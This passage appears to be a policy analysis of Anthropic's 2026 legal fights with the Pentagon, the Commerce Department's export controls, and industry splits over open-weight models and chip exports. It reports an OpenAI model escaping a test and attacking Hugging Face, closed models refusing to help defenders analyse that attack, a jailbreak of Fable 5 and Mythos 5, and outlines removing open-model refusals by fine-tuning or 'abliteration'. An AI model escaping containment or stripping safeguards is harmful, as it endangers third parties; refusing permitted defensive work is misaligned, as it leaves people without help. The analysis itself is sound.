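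Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them.

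Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the justification for it, emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

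Michael's four-page memorandum contains the government's whole rationale. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon to run "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms and then began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". His complaint about the press gave Anthropic's lawyers their best argument, because the First Amendment protects a company that publicly criticises the government.

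### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the two laws give separate powers. Congress passed one in 2010 because it worried that foreign suppliers might tamper with military computers. It lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law before Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

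Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech and that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech. Lin held that Anthropic had made its case and that the government had not rebutted it. She also held that the test for government employees and contractors did not apply. That test balances their speech against the government's interest in doing its work, and she held that Anthropic would have won under it too.

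Lin also ruled that officials had violated the Fifth Amendment by penalising Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond. She found that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that nothing in that law let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin rejected one claim, that the administration had violated the separation of powers.

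The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchasing during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation and Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

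The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. Katsas and Rao treated an unpredictable model as a risk that the secretary could act on. Lin reasoned that every vendor's model is unpredictable, so unpredictability cannot explain why officials punished only one vendor. Her reasoning is more convincing on motive, and it is supported by the fact that the Pentagon kept bargaining with a supposed saboteur. The D.C. Circuit's majority has a better argument about who should judge technical risk in wartime. But the two courts directly contradict each other on the First Amendment, since Lin found that the government had violated it and the majority found that it had not.

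For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 act, but it cannot stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Neither ruling is final. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the government's Ninth Circuit appeal as open in October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

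### Fifteen briefs to one

People and groups with no direct stake in a lawsuit can file an amicus brief, a written argument meant to help the court. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic's supporters filed fifteen such briefs on 22 April, and one brief supporting the government followed the next day. Several of the same groups, and a few others, filed in San Francisco. In March, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) summarised the main arguments in the San Francisco briefs.

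| Who filed | Side | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), EFF, Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress, First Amendment Lawyers Association | Anthropic | The government retaliated against speech and tried to compel it |
| ACLU, Center for Democracy and Technology | Anthropic | Existing law does not protect Americans from AI surveillance, so Anthropic's advocacy matters |
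| Former service secretaries and retired officers | Anthropic | Misusing security powers damages the military's relations with its suppliers |
| Microsoft and trade associations | Anthropic | The ban creates costs and uncertainty for every contractor |
| Nearly 50 OpenAI and Google employees | Anthropic | Punishment will silence debate about AI's risks |
| American Federation of Government Employees | Anthropic | The ban is part of a campaign against the administration's critics |
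| Access Now, Center for Constitutional Rights and two others | Neither | The Pentagon and Anthropic were already breaking the law together |
| Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute | Government | Officials accountable to voters must decide how to fight wars |

The civil liberties groups defended Anthropic for different reasons. FIRE, EFF and Cato argued that Anthropic expresses itself through Claude's design, so forcing the company to change that design is compelled speech. As evidence of retaliation, Cato pointed out that Hegseth had criticised the company's "ideological whims" and called its "stance" incompatible with American principles. In June, EFF (2026) and the same four partners repeated both arguments in San Francisco.

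If a model's safeguards are the company's speech, as the design argument holds, a developer could also challenge a law requiring particular safeguards as compelled speech. Some of Anthropic's other defenders would dislike that result. Lin's ruling on retaliation does not depend on this theory, because Anthropic's public statements about surveillance and weapons are speech under any definition.

ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote mostly about the people the Pentagon might watch. They described how much data military and other agencies already collect, and how AI tools could use it to invade privacy and profile people by race or religion. EFF's Guariglia made a similar point to Congress about inferring which mosque someone attends from their phone and browsing records. The ACLU and the Center concluded that Anthropic's demand for limits was valuable because the law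 had not supplied any. The ACLU thus treated the contract terms as a stopgap, whereas FIRE and Cato were more concerned with the company's right to set its own terms.

Other rights groups declined to help Anthropic. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Abolitionist Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project accused the company and the Pentagon of "already jointly committing war crimes" in the war with Iran. They argued that the armed forces were using Claude to pick targets too quickly for people to judge whether each strike was lawful. Three of the four, including the Tech Justice Law Project (2026), filed again in June. A civil liberties group could therefore oppose the Pentagon's demand and still reject Anthropic as a champion of rights.

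Conservatives and security professionals widened the alliance. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed jointly with Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. It had already published *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026), a letter to the armed services committees whose signatories described themselves as coming from different parties. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026) objected to a "government-wide boycott". Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the company in April and again in October, when he and other former officials argued that Anthropic's position strengthened the country's lead in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Security arguments about AI competition are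 usually made against regulation, but these former officials used one against the Pentagon.

The fifteen-to-one count shows how broad the alliance was, but it is weak evidence about the merits. People rarely write in support of the government, which has its own lawyers, and Anthropic lost in that court anyway.

### The argument about a private veto

Thayer (2026) defended the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He argued that a supplier that can withhold or put conditions on an essential technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. He agreed with Lin, however, that national security claims should not end judicial review. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think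 tank founded by former Trump officials, is clearly sympathetic to the administration, but the argument deserves an answer.

Michael gave the best example in a court declaration. He recalled Anthropic executives saying in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Generals would not want to make such a call during an attack. Hegseth could also say that other vendors had accepted his terms.

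However, Anthropic could not switch Claude off or alter it once the Pentagon had installed it, so its "veto" was a contract term that the Pentagon had accepted for more than a year. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company if it disliked that term. Thayer's reasoning justifies replacing Claude in weapons and intelligence systems, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit upheld. It does little to justify Hegseth's order that a company making boots or trucks for the army must also stop using Claude in its payroll office.

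### Executive Order 14409 and the National Security Agency

The administration had just complained that one model was too restricted, but while the lawsuits were under way, it began to worry that models were too dangerous. By mid-April, according to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws, even though Trump had told every agency to stop using the company's products.

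Executive Order 14409 created a classified process through which the NSA's director decides which AI models are covered. The developer of a covered model can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, mainly so that government experts can test what the model could do in a cyberattack. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis of the system, notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

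There is a good case for using the NSA to assess AI models. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so its staff know better than any civilian regulator what a skilled attacker could do with a new tool. But this work also gives it a conflict of interest, because an agency that breaks into foreign computers benefits from unrepaired flaws and may want privileged access to the models it assesses. Civil libertarians also remember that the NSA designed the Clipper chip.

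Because the process is classified, a developer cannot easily argue that its model falls outside a definition it is not allowed to read, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat similar models alike. Publishing a list of covered models would let critics check for favouritism without revealing how the NSA tests the models.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days after signing the order, the administration abandoned the voluntary approach in one case, which Rasser (2026) describes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, getting past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Within about a day, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary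 Howard Lutnick sent Amodei an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could use either model.

The restriction covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again by 1 July.

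Amazon's role is awkward because it is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, but also develops its own. Its warning may have been proper, and a company that finds a dangerous flaw ought to report it. But Rasser objects that officials acted on one company's claim about another without any established way of checking it. He calls this "the very definition of capture", meaning that a private interest controls public decisions. He proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers and protection from political pressure.

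The letter's legal basis is also doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the rule on sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the country. A *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites points out that the software never leaves the country when somebody types a question into a model on an American server, so it is unclear whether the rule covers that use. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later.

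EFF published its criticism on 18 June, while the models were still offline. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, described the administration's policy as "haphazard at best" and treated the letter as a continuation of its "war on Anthropic". They made several separate arguments:

- Finding and exploiting software flaws was "hardly a new feat" for a language model, and competitors were already catching up with Mythos.
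- The government had left comparable models from other companies under a voluntary system.
- Cybersecurity experts had warned in an open letter that the controls took the best tools away from people who repair flaws before attackers find them.
- Restricting access to software threatens free expression, as EFF had argued in the encryption cases of the 1990s.

Of these arguments, the one about competitors is the weakest defence of leaving Mythos alone. If several models are equally dangerous, the government could remove the inconsistency by controlling all of them. An ability that isn't new can also become more dangerous when a model can use it much faster. Anthropic thought Mythos too risky for general release in April, though EFF accuses the company of feeding the hype. The OpenAI model that escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face suggests that the danger is real and was never limited to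 Anthropic.

EFF's point about defenders is stronger, because officials could have reduced the harm while keeping the control. For instance, they could have exempted security teams at banks and hospitals in allied countries, as the Commerce Department exempted legitimate cybersecurity work when it rewrote its intrusion-software rule. Nationality is also hard to defend as the dividing line. Foreign intelligence services were one plausible threat, but an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the letter did not apply to Americans.

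Officials can fairly reply that a hearing would have taken too long once the safeguards had failed. Export law let the Commerce Department act the same day, and Congress had given it no more suitable power. The department withdrew the controls after 18 days, which is at least consistent with a real emergency that was then resolved. But this doesn't explain why the letter gave Anthropic no details, which the company would need to fix the safeguards.

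It is uncertain whether the June letter was retaliation, as EFF implied. Michael had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex", and Rasser accepts that an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. But the warning came from Amazon, and White House officials had been discussing cooperation on Mythos with Amodei in April. According to Conner, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That makes it less likely that officials were only retaliating against Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

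### The unpublished framework

The administration has not published the framework it reportedly finished in August. Conner lists basic questions that remain open as a result, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether participating developers may share their models with other governments. A company in London or Paris cannot know whether an American developer has promised Washington not to let British or French officials test a model first.

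Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company may be free to refuse a request, but it has seen Anthropic lose its federal customers in February and its two best models in June. EFF made the same point in June, writing that the Pentagon's sanctions showed companies that they must do as the government wished or suffer similar treatment. Officials could answer that a firm always has reasons to please a large customer and that nobody has penalised a developer for skipping a review. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework provides for penalties without seeing its text.

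Gold (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had written to the White House asking it to publish its AI framework. They could agree on this without agreeing on what the rules should be, because a group that wants the review to be compulsory and a group that wants to abolish it both need to know what it requires.

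Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, has sued for government records. It had earlier backed the OpenAI and Google employees' brief in the Pentagon case, arguing that limits on mass surveillance and autonomous killing "command bipartisan support" (Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*). Such suits usually rest on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold properly classified material and companies' confidential business information, so even a successful suit might produce the procedures and deadlines with the technical thresholds redacted.

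The government has a plausible reason to keep those thresholds secret. A developer who knew which test results would make a model "covered" might train it to score just below the line, and a foreign government would learn which abilities American officials feared most. This reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, because knowing who can see a submitted model, how long officials may keep it and how a company can appeal wouldn't help an attacker.

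### What the groups were defending

In both episodes civil libertarians objected mainly to how the government used its power, and they took no common position on AI regulation. Noble and McSherry accepted that cyber risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations" and asked that any rules, however strict, be "rational and evenhanded". The ACLU wanted tighter legal limits on what the state could do with AI, while Cato generally wants fewer rules for business. They could all oppose the Pentagon because a retaliation claim doesn't depend on how dangerous Claude is or whether Congress should regulate it.

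EFF's beliefs about state power stayed the same whether the Pentagon complained that Claude had too many restrictions or the Commerce Department complained that foreigners had too much access to it, which is roughly what the Advocacy Coalition Framework predicts. As in the encryption fights, EFF was joined by other privacy groups, libertarians, and trade associations that feared for their members' sales. The security claim united these groups against the officials making it.

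Dislike of Trump could explain some of the alliance, but it doesn't account for Cato, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance or a former member of Trump's AI staff. The government employees' union said it saw the case as another attack on the president's critics, and many of the other groups were already fighting the administration over unrelated matters. A better test of the alliance would be a Democratic president using the same powers against a company that progressives disliked, which isn't possible yet.

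AI safety groups were largely absent from the Pentagon case. Through August, the D.C. Circuit's docket listed no brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety or Public First Action. Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI systems, came closest by signing the Foundation for American Innovation's brief. Individual employees of OpenAI and Google did make a safety argument, telling the San Francisco court that today's best systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting".

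The docket doesn't show why the organisations stayed out of the case, and their absence doesn't mean they supported the Pentagon. They may have spent their money on Congress instead. A brief from Public First Action would have looked like a returned favour, because Anthropic had supported its campaign. The legal argument may also have deterred them, because a group that wants Congress to require safeguards has good reason not to sign a brief calling safeguards protected speech. EFF and the safety groups are on opposite sides of that question, even though both thought Anthropic was right to refuse the Pentagon.

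## How industry divides over open-weight models and chip exports

In March 2026 Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. In July it led an open letter defending open-weight models, and Anthropic was the only leading American lab not to sign. Nvidia signed, although the previous autumn it had fought a bill, supported by both Microsoft and Anthropic, to limit its chip sales to China. All three companies said they were defending the country's security or its lead in AI. The products each firm sells explain most but not all of these positions.

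### Why open weights worry security officials

Companies usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes how it responds without erasing what it knows. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples of obedient answers until it stops refusing, using far less computing power than it took to build the model. Another method, called abliteration, is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edit the weights to suppress it. People can already download models with their refusals removed from Hugging Face, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026).

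Developers also cannot recall published weights or repair their safeguards, and supporters of open models mostly accept this. The signers of the July letter conceded the point and added that modified versions are hard to trace.

The danger of removing an open-weight model's safeguards depends on what the model can do. A criminal gains little by removing them from a weak model, which is partly why the NTIA advised the government in 2024 to monitor open weights without restricting them. The question of whether to restrict them became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with about 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), it approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

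Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, also accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using restricted Nvidia chips acquired through Thailand. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it can give a developer with few chips abilities that cost someone else a great deal to develop. Kratsios published no technical evidence. According to SecureWorld, several researchers doubt distillation alone explains K3, partly because Fable had been back on sale for only about two weeks when K3 appeared. Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had used some 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

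Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would be a poor response to the officials' worries, because it would not stop a terrorist from downloading a model and would punish American users for something Moonshot allegedly did.

### The July 2026 letter

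Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories to the letter that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, shared on 24 July. They included developers of open models (Meta, Mistral and Reflection), hardware companies (Nvidia and Dell), investors (Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator), open-source organisations (Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation) and the defence contractor Palantir. CrowdStrike was the only large cybersecurity company among them.

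OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend, and Cisco, Cloudflare, AMD and the security firm Palo Alto Networks followed within days. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories, including Amazon, Intel, SpaceX and the security firms Zscaler and Snyk. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded the letter.

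The signers argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models that they can run and modify themselves. They also wrote that many teams can search an open model for weaknesses, while a closed model can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They warned that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure for the country.

The idea that public scrutiny makes a product safer comes from open-source software, and it only partly fits AI models. When volunteers fix a flaw in an open-source web server, the people who run the server install the fix because it protects them. Openness likewise helps outsiders find an AI model's weaknesses and honest users repair them, but a criminal running the model has no reason to install a better safeguard.

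The signers had better evidence for their claim about access. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the data looked like hacking. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on their own servers. It reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, using the Hugging Face case as its main example. The alliance has 37 founding companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

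The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them. It is weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights, since a closed lab could give trusted defenders a less restrictive version. Anthropic already gives vetted organisations access to its cyber models through Project Glasswing. But a company under attack may not be on the list or have time to apply. The attack also came from a closed lab's models, which supports the signers' point that keeping weights private does not guarantee safety.

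In a reply on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei agreed that open models increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Both sides could be right about different fields, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in hours, while vaccinating a country takes much longer. The Hugging Face case is therefore weak evidence about whether to publish a model that is good at biology.

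### How open-source advocates took up security arguments

Andreessen Horowitz used to treat security warnings as a way for large companies to hold back small ones. In 2024, after the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI advisory board, the firm published an op-ed in *The Wall Street Journal* complaining that none of the board's 22 members represented a start-up. The firm argued that the "true purpose" of AI regulation was to suppress open source and deter competitors, and compared this to Microsoft's attacks in the 1990s on the security of Linux, the open-source operating system. It also quoted warnings about powerful or open models from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the president of Microsoft. Two years later, all three companies signed the open-weights letter along with Andreessen Horowitz.

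The op-ed also made its own security argument, supporting the goal of keeping China from dominating AI and citing studies that suggested open models could give the Defense Department an advantage. By 2026, security had become one of the main arguments for openness. Huang wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft linked them to national security and American competitiveness. Nvidia's alliance asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

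Advocates also argue that if Washington restricts American open models, the world will build on Chinese ones. The signers warned against driving innovation overseas but never mentioned China in the letter. This vagueness and the letter's general praise of openness suited signers who wanted different things. Reflection and Arcee, which develop open models in the United States, would probably gain if Washington banned their Chinese competitors. Replit builds coding tools on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

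### Chip exports set customers against their supplier

Export controls already required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD certify that they had met American demand first. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, which all needed chips, supported the bill, while Meta and Google took no public position, according to Outlook Business's *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*. The supporters also favoured a clause that would have let "trusted entities" export chips without a licence (investingLive, 2025). That would have made it easier for cloud firms to equip their own data centres abroad.

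Nvidia spent $3.5 million on lobbying that year and insisted that it would not deprive American customers. Both sides made the national security argument about competition, which campaigners normally use against rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI safety group, called advanced chips a "jet engine" for the American AI industry (MacKenzie, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*). Its president, Brad Carson, argued that every chip sold abroad was one that Americans could not use. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association with 80 member companies, told congressional leaders that the bill would burden American chipmakers while their Chinese rivals faced nothing similar (ITI 2025).

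The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act on 9 October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025), supporters framed the act as "America first" to appeal to the administration. The administration opposed it anyway. According to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, David Sacks had already urged Republican senators to drop the measure, other White House officials lobbied against it in November, and negotiators left it out of the final NDAA in December.

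In 2026 legislators tried again with three bills:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China and similar countries for 18 months, and give Congress a say in licences for less advanced chips.
- **MATCH Act:** would press American allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.
- **Chip Security Act:** would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, so that officials could detect smuggling.

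The strictest way to verify a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message left, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could prove that a chip sold to Norway is not in China without revealing which building it is in. A company could also satisfy the bill with inspections or signed statements.

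Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared controls built into chips with the Clipper chip. The comparison is misleading as an argument against the Chip Security Act, because the Clipper chip would have let officials listen to phone calls, whereas the bill's location checks show where a machine is. Nvidia mostly attacked remote kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, CAIS Action Fund, points out that the bill does not require them. The commercial lesson of the 1990s is more relevant. Foreigners avoided encryption that Washington could unlock, and ITI similarly warned that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free".

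The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that "of course we can do this". Foster co-sponsors the chip security bill and has nothing in writing to confirm the remark. Some of the bill's supporters also have a commercial stake in it. OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) reports that six firms that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed it in June.

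The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. It approved the Chip Security Act in March, by 42 votes to 0 according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills, but by voice vote according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee put all three bills into a package of amendments to the defence bill, despite what *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) calls "significant opposition in the tech industry".

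By August the White House opposed the bills, Semafor reported, and in September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying it to have them removed or softened (Mills (2026), *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The bills still advanced in Congress. House and Senate leaders agreed to put them into the defence package (Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them (Political Wire (2026), *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Congress has yet to pass the package.

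This result fits poorly with Yandle's theory that rules succeed when principled campaigners and profiting businesses both want them. The GAIN AI Act would have given Microsoft and Amazon priority for scarce chips, but it failed. The 2026 bills offer cloud firms much less and have advanced further. News events probably helped these bills. A week before the March vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November, senators from both parties cited allegations involving Huang when they demanded tighter controls, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Legislators may have responded more to these events than to any new argument about security.

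Measures that target smuggling without restricting lawful sales are much easier to pass. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously approved rewards for people who report illegal chip exports (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Even ITI wanted a bigger budget for the bureau that enforces the controls.

The table sets out what each large firm mainly sells beside the positions it took.

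| Company | Main business | Open-weights letter | Chip export bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Signed on the first day | Fought the GAIN AI Act and the 2026 bills |
| AMD | Chips | Signed later | Lobbied against the 2026 bills |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Signed on the first day | Backed the GAIN AI Act |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | Signed later | Backed the GAIN AI Act |
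| Meta | Advertising; open-weight models | Signed on the first day | No public position on the GAIN AI Act |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models | Signed later | No public position on the GAIN AI Act |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Did not sign | Backed the GAIN AI Act |

The positions on chips follow commercial interest closely. Chipmakers wanted foreign customers, while large buyers wanted priority access to chips. Nvidia's support for open models also fits, because anyone who runs one needs chips. But Google and OpenAI sell closed models, so based on commercial interest alone, they would have been expected to stay off the letter, as Anthropic did.

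### Do closed labs gain from rules that burden open rivals?

On 22 July, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Sacks and other critics called this an attempt at regulatory capture through safety rules that would keep competitors out. OpenAI signed the letter four days later. This did not fully reverse its position, because its spokesperson had already said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and had asked for a national framework for evaluating new models. The signers opposed only "premature restrictions", so OpenAI can still lobby for testing.

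Closed labs have an obvious motive, since they sell access to something that open developers give away. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public that summer. Anthropic may also have lost business to Kimi K3, if Moonshot did copy Fable. The Next Web adds that when the government barred foreigners from Fable in June, Anthropic objected that competitors offered the same abilities, an argument open-weight developers could also make.

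Anthropic's accusers have commercial interests too. Sacks, Andreessen Horowitz and Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark all invest in technology companies. Gurley attributed Anthropic's position to its "corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, who also drew attention to Anthropic's absence, founded a Chinese company that makes open models.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights. He argued against stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be terrorists. He also acknowledged that a ban would protect American labs from competition. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. On Anthropic's June complaint, The Next Web suggests the company could answer that selling access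 to a model it still controls is different from publishing one that anyone can copy forever.

Amodei's argument against a ban is some evidence of sincerity, because few companies would gain more from a ban than Anthropic. But he risked little by making it, since most of the industry had already opposed a ban. His consistency is better evidence. The Next Web, which is critical of Anthropic, accepts that he has held the same view of published weights for years, so he held it before Chinese open models threatened his business.

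Even a testing rule that treats all models alike can favour closed ones. Suppose a closed model and an open model are both capable of helping someone make a virus. The closed lab can pass the test by showing that its filters block such requests. The tester cannot give the open developer credit for filters that users can remove, so the open model fails. That result would reflect a real difference in danger, but it would also remove a competitor, so people concerned about safety and companies seeking a monopoly could support the same rule.

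So far the labs have not obtained such a rule. Biden's diffusion rule exempted published weights, and the June 2026 export controls applied to Anthropic. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic switched off Fable, and presented the shutdown as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Zhipu's shares rose 33 per cent. In that case a security rule helped an open developer at a closed lab's expense.

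Choices that burden the labs would be better evidence of their motives. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months, public reports, and penalties that the state's attorney general could seek in court. OpenAI supported a milder version without these requirements. The stricter bill would have burdened Anthropic, though a lab with a large safety staff could comply more easily than a smaller competitor.

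Anthropic could also publish the weights of an old, weak Claude model, which would probably earn the company little anyway. Amodei calls harmless open models a "public good" and cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer. If researchers showed that users could not restore a model's dangerous abilities, a lab with sincere concerns should support publishing that model, even if it competed with Claude.

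The same question applies to the letter's signers, who want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Nvidia could say what test result would persuade it that a developer should keep a model's weights private. If no result would persuade it, its position is probably as commercially motivated as its allies say Anthropic's is.

### Where open-source advocates and civil libertarians part

Both camps would oppose a licence requirement for publishing weights, and some of their arguments overlap. In June, EFF cited cybersecurity experts' warning that the controls on Anthropic had deprived defenders of the best tools. The open-weights signers made a similar argument in July. Some people belong to both camps. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing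 research".

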